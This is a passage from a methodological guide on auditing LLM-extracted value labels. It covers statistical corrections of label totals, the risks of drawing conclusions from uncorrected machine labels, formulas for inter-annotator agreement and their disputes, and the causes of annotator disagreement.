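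The human check may not have covered the swapped pairs. Arora and colleagues write that they checked "chosen instances" from each set. If this means the answers chosen in the original data, no annotator looked at the labels that caused a swap. If those labels are as accurate as the checked ones, about 22,000 of the 35,352 swaps in the empathy set switched the preference to an answer that annotators wouldn't have called empathetic.

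Arora and colleagues say they didn't need noise-free sets, only sets that make models express the value. By their extractor's count, training alone raised the average share of answers with the target value from 1.4% to 8.8% in the base version of Llama 3.1, which had no earlier training as an assistant, but only from 2.8% to 4.5% in a Mistral model that was already an assistant. Telling the Mistral model to express the value raised its share to 42.9%. Wrong labels may be one reason training had so little effect, but the training was also fairly light, and the study can't separate the two.

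### Correcting a total

An audit usually needs a total, such as the share of texts that express honesty, and a researcher can correct a total without finding every wrong label. Suppose an extractor finds honesty in 23% of 100,000 texts. Annotators label a random 500 of them blind, with this result:

| | Annotators: yes | Annotators: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor: yes | 80 | 40 | 120 |
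| Extractor: no | 10 | 370 | 380 |
| Total | 90 | 410 | 500 |

The extractor matches the annotators on 450 of 500 texts, which is 90% accuracy. But it overcounts honesty, because it wrongly adds the label four times as often as it misses it.

Each checked text stands for 200 texts in the dataset. The 40 false labels therefore represent about 8,000 texts, and the 10 missed ones about 2,000. The extractor found honesty in 23,000 texts, so the corrected total is

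23,000 − 8,000 + 2,000 = 17,000,

or 17%. The uncorrected figure was too high by about a third.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, gave this approach its name and extended it to medians, regressions and other statistics. For a simple share, the formula is much older, and survey statisticians know it as the difference estimator:

corrected share = machine's share in all texts − (machine's share in checked texts − human share in checked texts)
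= 23% − (24% − 18%) = 17%.

The annotators' labels alone would have given a share of 18%. The corrected figure is lower because the extractor marked honesty as present in 24% of the checked texts but only 23% of the whole dataset, which suggests that the sample, by chance, contained slightly too many texts with honesty.

The margin of error depends on how much the gap between machine and human varies from text to text. The gap is +1 for the 40 false labels, −1 for the 10 missed ones and 0 for the other 450. Its mean is 0.06 and the mean of its square is 0.10, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06² = 0.0964. The machine's own yes-or-no labels have a variance of 0.23 × 0.77 = 0.1771, but this hardly matters because there are 100,000 of them. The 95% margin is

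1.96 × √(0.0964/500 + 0.1771/100,000) ≈ 0.027,

or 2.7 percentage points. Without the machine's labels, the 500 human labels would give 18% ± 3.4 points. To get down to 2.7 points, the researcher would need about 760 human labels.

The correction works even if the extractor is bad, since its errors show up in the checked texts, but the result is less certain. With 60 false labels and 40 missed ones, for example, the margin of error would be 3.9 points, and the researcher would get a more certain result by ignoring the extractor's labels.

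The correction depends on two conditions that are easy to break. The checked texts have to come from the same population as the rest, so a researcher can't safely use verdicts on feedback conversations to correct a total for general traffic. The extractor also has to be independent of the checked texts. If the researcher used those 500 texts to improve the prompt, the extractor will probably make fewer mistakes on them than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small unless it is based on a fresh sample.

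### Other ways to make the correction

A tuned version of the formula gives the machine's labels less weight when they are less reliable. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies every machine label by an adjustable number, λ. Setting λ to 1 gives the correction above, and setting it to 0 uses only the human labels. The best value for the honesty example is about 0.64, which gives an estimate of 17.4% ± 2.4 points. Without the machine's labels, the researcher would need about 1,000 human labels to get the same margin of error.

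*Design-based supervised learning* reaches a similar answer in a different way. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023) describes the method, which was built for regressions, such as a test of whether honesty is more common in answers to medical questions. The method first predicts the human label for every text from the machine's label and other useful information, such as the topic. For each checked text, it then subtracts the prediction from the human label, multiplies the difference by the number of texts that the checked one represents, and adds the result to the prediction.

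If the machine's label is the only clue, the predictions come straight from the table. Annotators found honesty in 80 of the 120 texts with the label (66.7%) and in 10 of the 380 without it (2.6%). Across the dataset, that makes

0.23 × 66.7% + 0.77 × 2.6% ≈ 17.4%.

The gaps between the human labels and these predictions add up to zero, so no further correction is needed. The method is especially useful when some texts were more likely to be selected than others. In the justice example, each checked text with the label represents 5 texts and each one without it represents 330, and the formula uses those weights directly. The researcher has to know every text's chance of selection, and none can be zero.

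Epidemiologists use a third correction for imperfect medical tests. It needs the test's sensitivity, which is the same as recall (80/90, or 88.9%), and its specificity, the share of texts without the value that the machine correctly leaves unlabelled (370/410, or 90.2%). If the true share of honesty is p, the machine should say yes to 88.9% of those texts and, wrongly, to 9.8% of the others:

0.23 = 0.889p + 0.098(1 − p).

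Solving for p gives 16.7%.

| Method | Share of texts with honesty | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labels, uncorrected | 23% | ± 0.3 |
| 500 human labels alone | 18% | ± 3.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 17% | ± 2.7 |
| The same, with the best λ | 17.4% | ± 2.4 |
| Sensitivity and specificity | 16.7% | ± 3.3 |

The uncorrected figure has by far the smallest margin of error and is the furthest from the others. The margin is small because 100,000 texts leave almost no random error, but it doesn't account for the extractor's systematic mistakes.

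For value labels, it is risky to measure sensitivity and specificity on one dataset and reuse them on others, even though this saves work. Suppose the same extractor finds honesty in 8% of the texts in a new dataset. The equation then gives a share of about −2%, which is impossible. An extractor that wrongly labels 9.8% of texts without honesty should label at least 9.8% of all texts as containing it, so its specificity must be different on the new texts. A wrong share of 12% would be harder to notice because it is plausible.

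All these methods need a separate correction for each value. A study with 339 yes-or-no values, like Anthropic's comparison of Claude models, would need 339 corrections, and about 17 of the 95% confidence intervals would miss the true figure by chance. In the honesty example, reducing the margin of error for a single value to one percentage point would take about 4,000 checked texts. Correcting a few broad categories is more realistic. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with a free software package for planning such checks.

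### Wrong conclusions from uncorrected labels

Uncorrected errors are most harmful in comparisons. Suppose two AI models both express empathy in 20% of their answers, and an extractor finds 90% of these cases for each model. It also wrongly labels 5% of the first model's other answers and 15% of the second's, perhaps because the second often opens with "Great question!" The extractor will report empathy in 22% of the first model's answers and 30% of the second's. Overall, it labels 90% of the answers correctly, but the whole difference between the models comes from its errors. Running the extractor on more answers only makes the false difference look more certain. To remove it, the researcher has to check a sample of each model's answers and correct the two totals separately.

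Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often machine labels lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 labelling tasks from published social science and had 18 language models label the texts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, once with human labels and once with machine labels, and compared the conclusions. One hypothesis was that Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones.

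With labels from GPT-4o, the best model in the study, the tests found a significant difference in 26% of the cases where the human labels showed none. They missed 32% of the differences that the human labels did show, and got the direction wrong in another 4%. Baumann and colleagues combine these into an overall error rate, which was 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Random labels would have given an error rate of 53%. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of the difference was off by 40% on average.

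On one task, some combinations of model and prompt labeled accurately, with an F1 score of 0.93, but half the conclusions drawn from their labels were wrong. The rate of wrong conclusions had no significant correlation with agreement between human annotators. Results close to the usual threshold for statistical significance were the least reliable.

These models are much weaker than current ones, which probably make fewer labelling mistakes, so 31% is not a reliable estimate of the rate for a new extractor. It is more relevant to the studies by Huang and colleagues and by Arora and colleagues, whose extractors date from the same period. The human labels in the experiment were also unusually clean, because Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which annotators disagreed. Doing the same for value labels would remove many texts, since Arora and colleagues' three annotators had no choice in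 common on 46% of answers.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 ways to use a limited number of human labels. Mixing them with uncorrected machine labels left the rate of false positives (finding differences that don't exist) at 30% or more. Using 100 human labels alone cut it to around 10%, and the best correction cut it to the intended 5%. But the corrections missed many more real differences than the uncorrected mixture did, with a miss rate 60 percentage points higher in some cases. On average, using 1,000 human labels and no machine labels led to the fewest wrong conclusions, with an overall error rate of about 20%.

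This seems to contradict the honesty example, where the machine's labels added as much information as hundreds of human ones. Dataset size explains part of the difference. Baumann and colleagues used at most about 10,000 texts per task, so 1,000 human labels covered at least a tenth of each dataset and sometimes more than half. In a dataset of 300,000 conversations, people could label only a tiny fraction, so the machine's labels would add more. The corrections also have to estimate how far to trust the machine's labels, which is hard from 100 texts. A sensible precaution is to calculate both the corrected result and the result from human labels alone, and to be suspicious if they differ by more than their margins of error allow.

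The study also found that, by choosing among the tested models and a few rewordings of each prompt, a researcher could have produced a false difference for 94% of the hypotheses where no difference existed. Baumann and colleagues recommend deciding on the model and prompt in advance and reporting every combination tried. Claude listed four values for the product titles under one prompt and "none" under a stricter one, so a researcher using it to extract values could change the results by choosing the prompt.

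### What the corrected total refers to

A corrected total of 17% means that the annotators, following their instructions, would have found honesty in about 17% of the texts. All of these methods treat the human labels as correct, whether or not they are. If the codebook excludes recommending honesty to someone else, the annotators will say yes less often and the corrected total will fall, even though the texts and the machine's labels are the same.

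Correction also doesn't show which 8,000 or so of the 23,000 texts are wrongly labeled. The corrected total, an estimated 17,000, is enough for an audit, but a developer who wants to train a model on the honesty texts still has to relabel them, or use a stricter extractor and check it again.

Human labels also contain mistakes, and a second correction can account for some of them. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) defines the target as the label a text would get from a final, more careful review. Ordinary annotators label a sample, and an expert reviews a random part of it. The expert's decisions are used to correct the annotators' labels, which are then used to correct the machine's. In simulations and in tests on comments from Wikipedia discussions, this method reduced the typical error by 10 to 17% compared with using only the expert's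 labels, as long as the annotators' labels contained useful information.

Suppose an expert reviews a random 100 of the 500 honesty texts. The annotators had found honesty in 18 of them, and the expert finds it in 22, after removing 2 of the annotators' labels and adding 6. The annotators' share is 4 points too low, so the correction raises the total from 17% to 21%. But with only 100 reviewed texts, the 4-point correction has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so the annotators may not have been too strict.

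## Calculating agreement between annotators

A corrected total is only as reliable as the human labels it is based on, and other annotators might have labelled the same texts differently. To find out how often annotators differ, researchers have two or more people label the same texts independently and calculate their agreement. Different formulas for agreement can give very different results. For the verdicts in the next table, one common formula gives 0.11 and another gives 0.80.

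### Four formulas and one table

Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 machine labels, and each accepts 90.

| | Second annotator accepts | Second annotator rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator accepts | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First annotator rejects | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the annotators match, here (82 + 2)/100 = 84%. It is easy to understand but hard to compare across studies. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give two reasons. People match by chance more often when there are fewer categories. Two people picking at random match half the time with two categories, but only a tenth of the time with Schwartz's ten values. People also match by chance more often when one category is very common, as with the two readers who found honesty nearly everywhere.

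Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this. It is for two annotators who each put every item in exactly one category:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two would match if each kept her own rate of acceptance but ignored the texts. Here it is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so

κ = (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11.

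The annotators could have beaten chance by 18 percentage points, and they beat it by two.

Fleiss' kappa is for three or more annotators. For each item, it takes the share of pairs of annotators who match. If two of three annotators accept a label, one of the three possible pairs matches, so agreement on that label is 1/3. In general, if c annotators judge an item and nₖ of them choose category k,

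agreement on the item = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / [c(c − 1)],

and observed agreement is the average over all items. Chance agreement is Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of all verdicts, from all annotators together, that fall in category k. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends an older measure, Scott's pi, and not Cohen's kappa. For the table above it also comes to 0.11.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

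α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ.

Dₒ is the average distance between two verdicts on the same item, and Dₑ is the average distance between any two verdicts in the whole pool. For plain categories, the distance is 0 if the verdicts match and 1 if they don't. The two annotators gave 200 verdicts, of which 180 were acceptances and 20 were rejections, so

Dₑ = (2 × 180 × 20) / (200 × 199) = 0.181, and α = 1 − 0.16/0.181 = 0.12.

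The small difference from 0.11 comes from an adjustment for sample size. Alpha works with any number of annotators and with missing verdicts. A researcher can also replace the distances of 0 and 1 with finer ones, which makes alpha useful for lists of values.

Cohen's kappa can differ from the other two when one annotator is stricter. Suppose the first annotator accepts 98 labels and the second accepts 82, but they still both accept 82 and both reject 2. Agreement is still 84% and alpha 0.12, but Cohen's kappa rises to 0.17. This is because Cohen's kappa is calculated using each annotator's own acceptance rate, which lowers the agreement expected by chance when the rates differ. Artstein and Poesio recommend alpha or Fleiss' kappa for finding out whether other annotators would produce the same labels, because differences in strictness make that less likely. They also found that the choice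 rarely matters much in practice, and matters less with more annotators.

### The dispute over low kappa

The coefficients change a lot if the annotators accept only half the labels, for example if they both accept 42, both reject 42 and again split on 16.

| Measure | 90% accepted | 50% accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 84% | 84% |
| Chance agreement (Cohen) | 82% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |
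| Fleiss' kappa | 0.11 | 0.68 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.68 |

Accept-or-reject checks tend to resemble the 90% column, because a reasonably good extractor gets most labels right and annotators who can see a plausible label are inclined to accept it. Blind labelling from a long list is skewed the other way, because most values are absent from most texts.

The statistician Kilem Gwet regards the low kappa as a defect of the statistic. In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) gives an example in which two people judge whether each of 125 study participants has some trait. Both say yes for 118 participants, they disagree on 7, and they never both say no. They agree 94.4% of the time, but Scott's pi is −0.03, which means they agree less than expected by chance. Gwet expects these two judges to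 be reliable and attributes the low score to how pi and kappa estimate chance agreement.

His alternative, AC1, uses the same formula as kappa with a different estimate of chance. Gwet assumes that annotators who are sure of a verdict get it right, and that annotators who are unsure toss a coin. Only matches that involve a coin toss count as chance. Nobody can observe how often annotators toss a coin, so he estimates it from how evenly the verdicts divide, as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of acceptances. This gives 1 when half the verdicts are acceptances and 0.36 when 90% are. Half of the tosses produce a match, so chance agreement in the first column is 0.18, and

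AC1 = (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.80.

*High Agreement and High Prevalence* gives the version for K categories, in which chance agreement is Σ pₖ(1 − pₖ)/(K − 1).

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object that 0.18, which AC1 uses as the rate of chance agreement, is how often two annotators who ignored the texts would disagree. AC1 therefore rises as the verdicts become more lopsided, although lopsided verdicts make chance matches more likely. They also show that AC1 can be high when agreement is as low as possible. If two annotators each accept 90 of 100 labels and never reject the same one, kappa is −0.11 and AC1 is 0.76. If the annotators in the table had picked their ten rejections at random, AC1 would be about 0.78, barely below the 0.80 they actually got.

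Gwet also argues that AC1 is less biased than kappa. Vach and Gerke reply that he measured this bias against a "true" value built on his own assumptions about coin tosses, so AC1 unsurprisingly came closest to it.

Artstein and Poesio accept that kappa can be low when most labels are correct, but think the low value is justified. When one category is very common, annotators can agree and be right most of the time without telling the categories apart, so the real test is whether they agree on the rare category. When both annotators have the same acceptance rate, kappa measures this directly. The second annotator rejected 2 of the 10 labels that the first rejected, or 20%. By chance she would have rejected 10%, and kappa is the improvement over chance as a share of the possible improvement:

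(0.20 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10) = 0.11.

Each side is right about something. We would expect the 90% column if about 98.5% of the extractor's labels were correct and two annotators each judged 91% of labels accurately, doing equally well on right and wrong ones. The same annotators would produce the 50% column if only half the extractor's labels were correct. Their skill is the same in both cases, so Gwet is right that a low kappa doesn't prove they are careless. But in the first case, out of every 100 labels, an annotator would reject one or two wrong ones and eight or nine correct ones, so deleting every label she rejected would mostly remove good ones.

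A low kappa in a lopsided check is therefore a true warning about individual rejections. It doesn't show that the extractor is bad. Replacing kappa with AC1 hides the warning. It is clearer to report the agreement for acceptances and rejections separately, as twice the number of joint verdicts divided by the total number of such verdicts from both annotators:

acceptances: 2 × 82 / 180 = 91%
rejections: 2 × 2 / 20 = 20%.

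A researcher can also make the mix of correct and incorrect labels more even by adding distractors or labels that are likely to be wrong. But the resulting kappa applies to the altered mix, so the researcher shouldn't report it as the agreement on the extractor's ordinary output.

### Agreement on sets of labels

Annotators who label a conversation blind usually name several values. One might write {honesty, empathy} and another {honesty, transparency}. Counting this as a complete mismatch seems too harsh, since both found honesty.

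Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels in the two sets together. Here, one label is shared out of three, so the overlap is 1/3. MASI, which Passonneau (2006) describes in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, is stricter about conflicting labels. It multiplies the Jaccard overlap by 1 if the sets are identical, by 2/3 if one contains the other, by 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and by 0 if they share nothing. For the two sets above, this gives

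MASI = 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9.

The extra factor makes sense if an annotator who lists fewer values just stopped sooner, while one who lists a different value read the text differently.

To use either measure in alpha, the researcher subtracts it from 1 to get a distance. Three texts are enough to show the calculation:

| First annotator | Second annotator | Jaccard distance | MASI distance |
|---|---|---|---|
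| honesty, empathy | honesty, transparency | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| autonomy | autonomy | 0 | 0 |
| prudence, autonomy | prudence | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Dₒ is the average of a distance column, which is 0.39 for Jaccard. Dₑ is the average distance across all 15 possible pairs of the six sets, whether or not they come from the same text. For Jaccard, this is 0.81, so α = 1 − 0.39/0.81 = 0.52. The same labels give an alpha of 0.40 with MASI distances and 0.29 if only identical sets count as a match.

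Studies need to print the formula they used, because even "MASI" can refer to different formulas. Artstein and Poesio multiply two distances instead of two similarities. This reduces the distance between the first pair of sets from 8/9 to 4/9 and would raise alpha in the example to 0.72. The documentation of NLTK, a Python library for language processing, gives a MASI distance of 0.665 between a set of two labels and a set of four that contains it. Artstein and Poesio's formula gives about 0.17 for the same pair.

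The choice of distance can matter even more with real data. In one experiment, Artstein and Poesio asked people which passage of a dialogue a word such as "that" referred to. Alpha was 0.998 when they compared where the passage began in the whole dialogue, 0.167 when they compared how far before the word it began, and between 0.45 and 0.55 with three set-based distances. The first figure is so high because people nearly always chose a passage near the word, so their answers differed little compared with the length of the dialogue. But they didn't agree on exactly where the passage started.

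With a fixed list, researchers can also treat each value as a separate yes-or-no question, but they should not pool the answers into one percentage. The annotators who wrote {honesty, empathy} and {honesty, transparency} differ on two values. They would match on 80% of the questions with a list of ten values, and on 99.4% with a list of 339 like Anthropic's. Nearly all of the matches on the longer list would be obviously absent values that neither annotator ticked.

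### Matching free-form labels

With free-form labels, the overlap depends on which words count as the same. Suppose two people label the loan conversation:

- First annotator: honesty, financial prudence, autonomy, family harmony
- Second annotator: openness, thrift, self-determination, family harmony

If only identical wording counts, the two annotators share one label out of seven, or 14%. If "thrift" matches "financial prudence" and "self-determination" matches "autonomy", they share three out of five, or 60%. If "openness" also matches "honesty", they agree completely. The last match is debatable, because the second annotator may have meant openness to the brother's plan.

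A researcher can match the labels on two lists using a list of synonyms, or have another person or a language model match them. Software can also convert the labels to numbers and match pairs above a chosen level of similarity, but this can pair "honesty" with "dishonesty" because the two words occur in similar contexts. Whatever the method, each label should match at most one label on the other list. Otherwise, a vague label such as "care" could match "empathy", "family harmony" and "prudence" at once.

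Merging similar categories can raise agreement considerably, as studies of word meanings show. In one project Artstein and Poesio describe, people choosing the dictionary sense of a verb in a sentence agreed 71% of the time when all the senses were kept separate and 82% when similar senses counted as one. In another study, merging raised chance-corrected agreement on nouns from about 0.45 to 0.86. Artstein and Poesio caution that merging categories after annotation isn't the same as giving annotators fewer categories to begin with.

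A looser matching rule also makes labels from unrelated texts match more often, so the researcher can apply the same rule to lists from different conversations and use the result as the chance level. Suppose two people's lists for the same conversation overlap by 60% on average, and lists for different conversations overlap by 30% because annotators write "clarity" and "helpfulness" so often. Alpha is then about 1 − 0.4/0.7 = 0.43. If a looser rule raises the overlaps to 75% and 60%, alpha falls to 1 − 0.25/0.4 = 0.38 despite the higher raw overlap, because it is now harder to tell from the lists which conversation they came from.

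Partial credit is often more sensible than a yes-or-no match. Artstein and Poesio suggest adding the broader group to each specific label. If "honesty" and "transparency" both belong to the group "openness with others", the researcher compares {honesty, openness with others} with {transparency, openness with others}, which have a Jaccard overlap of 1/3. Clusters like the 266 in *Values in the Wild* could provide such groups. Researchers should choose the matching rule before calculating agreement, since anyone who tries several will be tempted to keep the one with the highest result.

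### Agreement on ratings

Some studies have annotators rate how strongly a text expresses a value. Ordinary kappa treats a difference between 0 and 0.5 as no better than one between 0 and 1. Weighted kappa, which Cohen introduced in 1968, gives larger differences a larger penalty:

weighted κ = 1 − (average penalty observed) / (average penalty expected by chance).

Suppose two annotators rate empathy in 100 answers as 0, 0.5 or 1. Each gives 50 answers a 0, 35 a 0.5 and 15 a 1. They match on 70 answers and are half a point apart on the other 30. Ordinary kappa is 0.50. Weighted kappa is 0.60 if the penalty for a disagreement is proportional to the difference between the ratings, and 0.72 if it is proportional to the square of that difference. All three figures are correct, so a study that reports "weighted kappa" should say which weights it used.

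Rank correlation measures whether two annotators put the texts in the same order. It runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. For example, if two annotators rate support for honesty from −2 to +2 and the second always scores one point higher than the first, their rank correlation is 1 even though they never give the same score. If the first annotator uses −2, −1, 0 and 1 equally often, ordinary kappa is −0.23, and weighted kappa is 0.33 when penalties are proportional to the size of the disagreement.

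Rank correlation is suitable if a developer only wants to know which of two answers is more honest. It is misleading if the developer keeps every answer that scores at least +1, because they would keep twice as many using the second annotator's scores.

### Who agrees with whom

The same coefficient can measure agreement between two people, between a person and the extractor, or between the extractor and a human label derived from the extractor's output. Readers need to know which it is, because only agreement between people shows whether different people would label the texts alike, and only if they worked independently and without seeing the same machine suggestions.

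*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* reports agreement among humans separately from agreement between humans and models. Its three authors, all doctoral students, and 13 language models each labelled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies, using the same written codebooks. The authors didn't discuss difficult cases with each other, since that would have given them information the models lacked. Apart from one older, weaker model, the models agreed with the authors about as often as the authors agreed with each other.

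*LLM Use for Mental Health* is harder to interpret. Two researchers checked 162 machine-labelled instances from social media posts. GPT-4.1-mini had chosen the values from a list of 12, including autonomy, privacy and trust. The study reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.95 for user values and calls it inter-rater reliability, which normally means agreement between people.

The paper doesn't say outright which labels alpha compares, but they are probably the model's label and a single human label for each instance. The human label matched the model's only if both researchers accepted the model's label. Otherwise, it became "the opposite". This rule produces only one human label per instance, and calculating alpha requires a second label to compare it with.

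If that is what happened, 0.95 mainly shows that the researchers accepted nearly all the labels. With 12 values, an alpha of 0.95 means that no more than seven or eight of the 162 labels were rejected by one or more researchers. That is a good result for the model, particularly because a single rejection counted against it, but it doesn't show how far the researchers agreed with each other.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that two people each accept a random 90% of the labels without reading the posts. Both people accept the same 81% of labels. If the 12 values are equally common and every rejected label counts as some other value, the alpha between the model and this "human consensus" is 0.79, but Cohen's kappa for the two people's verdicts is 0.

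The study's other results also fit this reading. Alpha was higher for user values (0.95) than for the mental health condition (0.91), although one would expect people to agree more about conditions, since posts often name one such as ADHD outright. The model could still have been better at values in this small sample, or the researchers may have had more trouble rejecting its value labels. If alpha describes the two researchers' verdicts, they agreed almost perfectly. With ten joint rejections, for example, a single disagreement in 162 would bring alpha down to 0.95.

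A published two-by-two table of the researchers' verdicts would show how many labels both accepted, how many both rejected and how many they disagreed on, so readers could calculate whichever agreement coefficient they prefer. The same study reports 100% agreement for a later check of 100 labels, but only "after discussion", so that figure doesn't measure independent agreement either.

### Thresholds and where they come from

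Researchers often describe their results with a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977.

| Kappa | Landis and Koch's description |
|---|---|
| 0 or below | poor |
| up to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21–0.40 | fair |
| 0.41–0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61–0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81–1.00 | almost perfect |

According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary but recommended them as a useful guide.

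Computational linguists mostly use a stricter rule from Klaus Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Values above 0.8 count as good, and values between 0.67 and 0.8 allow tentative conclusions. The rule became standard after Jean Carletta repeated it in a 1996 paper. As Artstein and Poesio point out, Krippendorff had been very cautious about 0.67, and by 2004 he called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard".

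Artstein and Poesio found in their own projects that only agreement values above 0.8 ensured labels of reasonable quality. But they describe choosing an adequate level as "little more than a black art" and doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose, since other researchers have built useful datasets with agreement of about 0.7.

A fixed cutoff is especially hard to defend for value labels because agreement scores depend so much on the data and the formula. The same two annotators can have "slight" agreement when the extractor is nearly always right and "substantial" agreement when it is right half the time. In the three-text example above, changing only the distance raised alpha from 0.29 to 0.72. Landis and Koch's descriptions also don't apply to AC1. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* describes AC1 as less sensitive to prevalence but warns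 against using those descriptions to interpret it, as do Vach and Gerke.

Passonneau argues that how much agreement a study needs depends on what the labels are for. For training data, the kind of disagreement matters as well as the amount. Artstein and Poesio cite simulations by Reidsma and Carletta in which models learned well from labels with a lot of random disagreement, but had trouble when the disagreements followed a pattern they could learn. If one annotator always ticks "curiosity" for a follow-up question, a model can learn her habit, even if overall agreement is high.

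### Margins of error and results for each label

Agreement coefficients also need a margin of error. Testing whether kappa is "significantly above zero" is of little use, because a positive result only rules out complete guesswork. Researchers commonly use bootstrapping to get a confidence interval. With 100 labelled items, for example, they draw 100 at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate kappa. They repeat this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the 95% interval. If a text has several labels, they have to draw whole texts rather than individual labels, because labels from the same text aren't independent.

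For the 90% table, the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.4, so a kappa of 0.11 is compatible with both chance and "fair" agreement. The interval is wide because kappa depends heavily on a few rejections. If the annotators had both rejected 4 of the 16 labels they disagreed on, kappa would have been 0.43. For the 50% table, the interval is about 0.54 to 0.82.

Software doesn't always calculate confidence intervals for agreement correctly. *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* shows that a widely used formula for the uncertainty of Fleiss' kappa, built into packages such as SPSS, is invalid for calculating them. Even a correct interval usually accounts only for the choice of texts, so with two annotators it doesn't show how much the result would change with a different pair.

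Researchers should also report agreement for each value separately, because pooling values can make agreement look higher than it is. Suppose two annotators check 100 "financial prudence" labels and 100 "empathy" labels. Each accepts 95% of the prudence labels and 40% of the empathy labels, but picks them at random. Kappa for each value is 0. If the researcher pools all 200 labels, the annotators agree on 71% of them, chance agreement is 56%, and kappa is 0.34. The pooled kappa is above 0 only because both annotators accept prudence labels more often than empathy labels.

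Reporting agreement separately for each value requires larger samples when a verdict is rare. Krippendorff recommends including enough items to expect at least five chance matches in every category. In the 90% table, we would expect only one joint rejection by chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 100). Reaching five takes 500 labels, or 2,000 if annotators reject only 5% of labels. Doing this for each of 15 values would be expensive. Researchers who can't afford it can still report the counts for each value, so that readers can see when a coefficient depends on two or three rejections.

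## Deciding what to do when annotators disagree

Suppose three people label the loan conversation blind, and only two of them tick "empathy". An agreement coefficient reflects the mismatch, but a researcher who needs reference labels still has to decide whether the extractor was right to propose "empathy", which depends partly on why the third person didn't tick it.

### Four causes

An annotator may disagree by mistake. For example, she might skim the advice, miss the sentence about the repayment date, and leave "accountability" unticked. She would change her answer if someone pointed to the sentence.

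The codebook may be unclear, for example about whether recommending honesty to someone else counts as honesty.

The text may support several readings. When the assistant says that only the woman can decide, it could be respecting her autonomy or politely avoiding her question. A better definition of autonomy wouldn't show which.

Annotators may also understand the value differently, for example if only one of them thinks empathy requires words of sympathy. A codebook can impose one definition, but if a developer wants to know what users would call empathetic, the disagreement is part of what the developer is trying to measure.

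| Cause | If the same person labels the text again | Her justification | Where the disagreements occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | She often changes her answer | Overlooks a relevant passage | Scattered, or mostly from one careless person |
| Unclear codebook | She usually keeps to her own rule | Relies on a rule that others don't use | In certain labels or types of case |
| Several readings | She may go either way | Interprets the same passage differently | In certain texts, whoever labels them |
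| Different understanding of the value | She usually keeps her answer | Sees the same thing but names it differently | Between the same people, across many texts |

These are only tendencies, and the causes can occur together.

### Labelling the same text twice

In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive. The same people labelled the same texts again two weeks later. They repeated their own earlier answer 74.2% of the time and matched one another 66.7% of the time. The researchers had picked texts that earlier annotators disagreed on, so both figures are probably lower than they would be for ordinary texts.

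Two people with identical views who were this inconsistent would agree with each other on only about 74% of texts, the same rate at which each agrees with herself, and disagree on about 26%. The crowdworkers disagreed on 33%, so inconsistency alone could explain roughly three quarters of their disagreement, without any lasting difference of opinion.

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest using the two rates together to work out why annotators disagree. If people are consistent with themselves but not with each other, they probably have different, stable views. If they are inconsistent in both ways, the text may be ambiguous or the work careless. The idea is plausible, but their test didn't confirm it. Two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward ones, and the categories weren't significantly related to either rate. However, the researchers agreed poorly on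 the sorting, with a kappa between 0.02 and 0.47 depending on the task, so unreliable sorting may explain the result.

Annotators' views can also change between rounds. When the two annotators in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* rescored 250 texts, their new scores were closer to each other than to their own earlier scores. They had apparently moved towards a shared idea of the scale, so the changes were more than random inconsistency.

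### Asking annotators for their reasons

Written explanations can help separate mistakes from reasonable disagreements, especially if annotators review them later. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested this in *VariErr NLI*, using a task in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four annotators labelled 500 items and wrote a sentence to explain each label. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each explanation made sense.

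Annotators accepted 89% of their own explanations, but on 188 of the 500 items, at least one person rejected their own answer. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 for the original labels. It rose to 0.50 when the researchers removed labels that the same annotator had given and later rejected, and to 0.69 when they instead kept only labels that at least two of the other three annotators had approved. Even then, items had an average of 1.28 different labels, so some disagreement remained after review.

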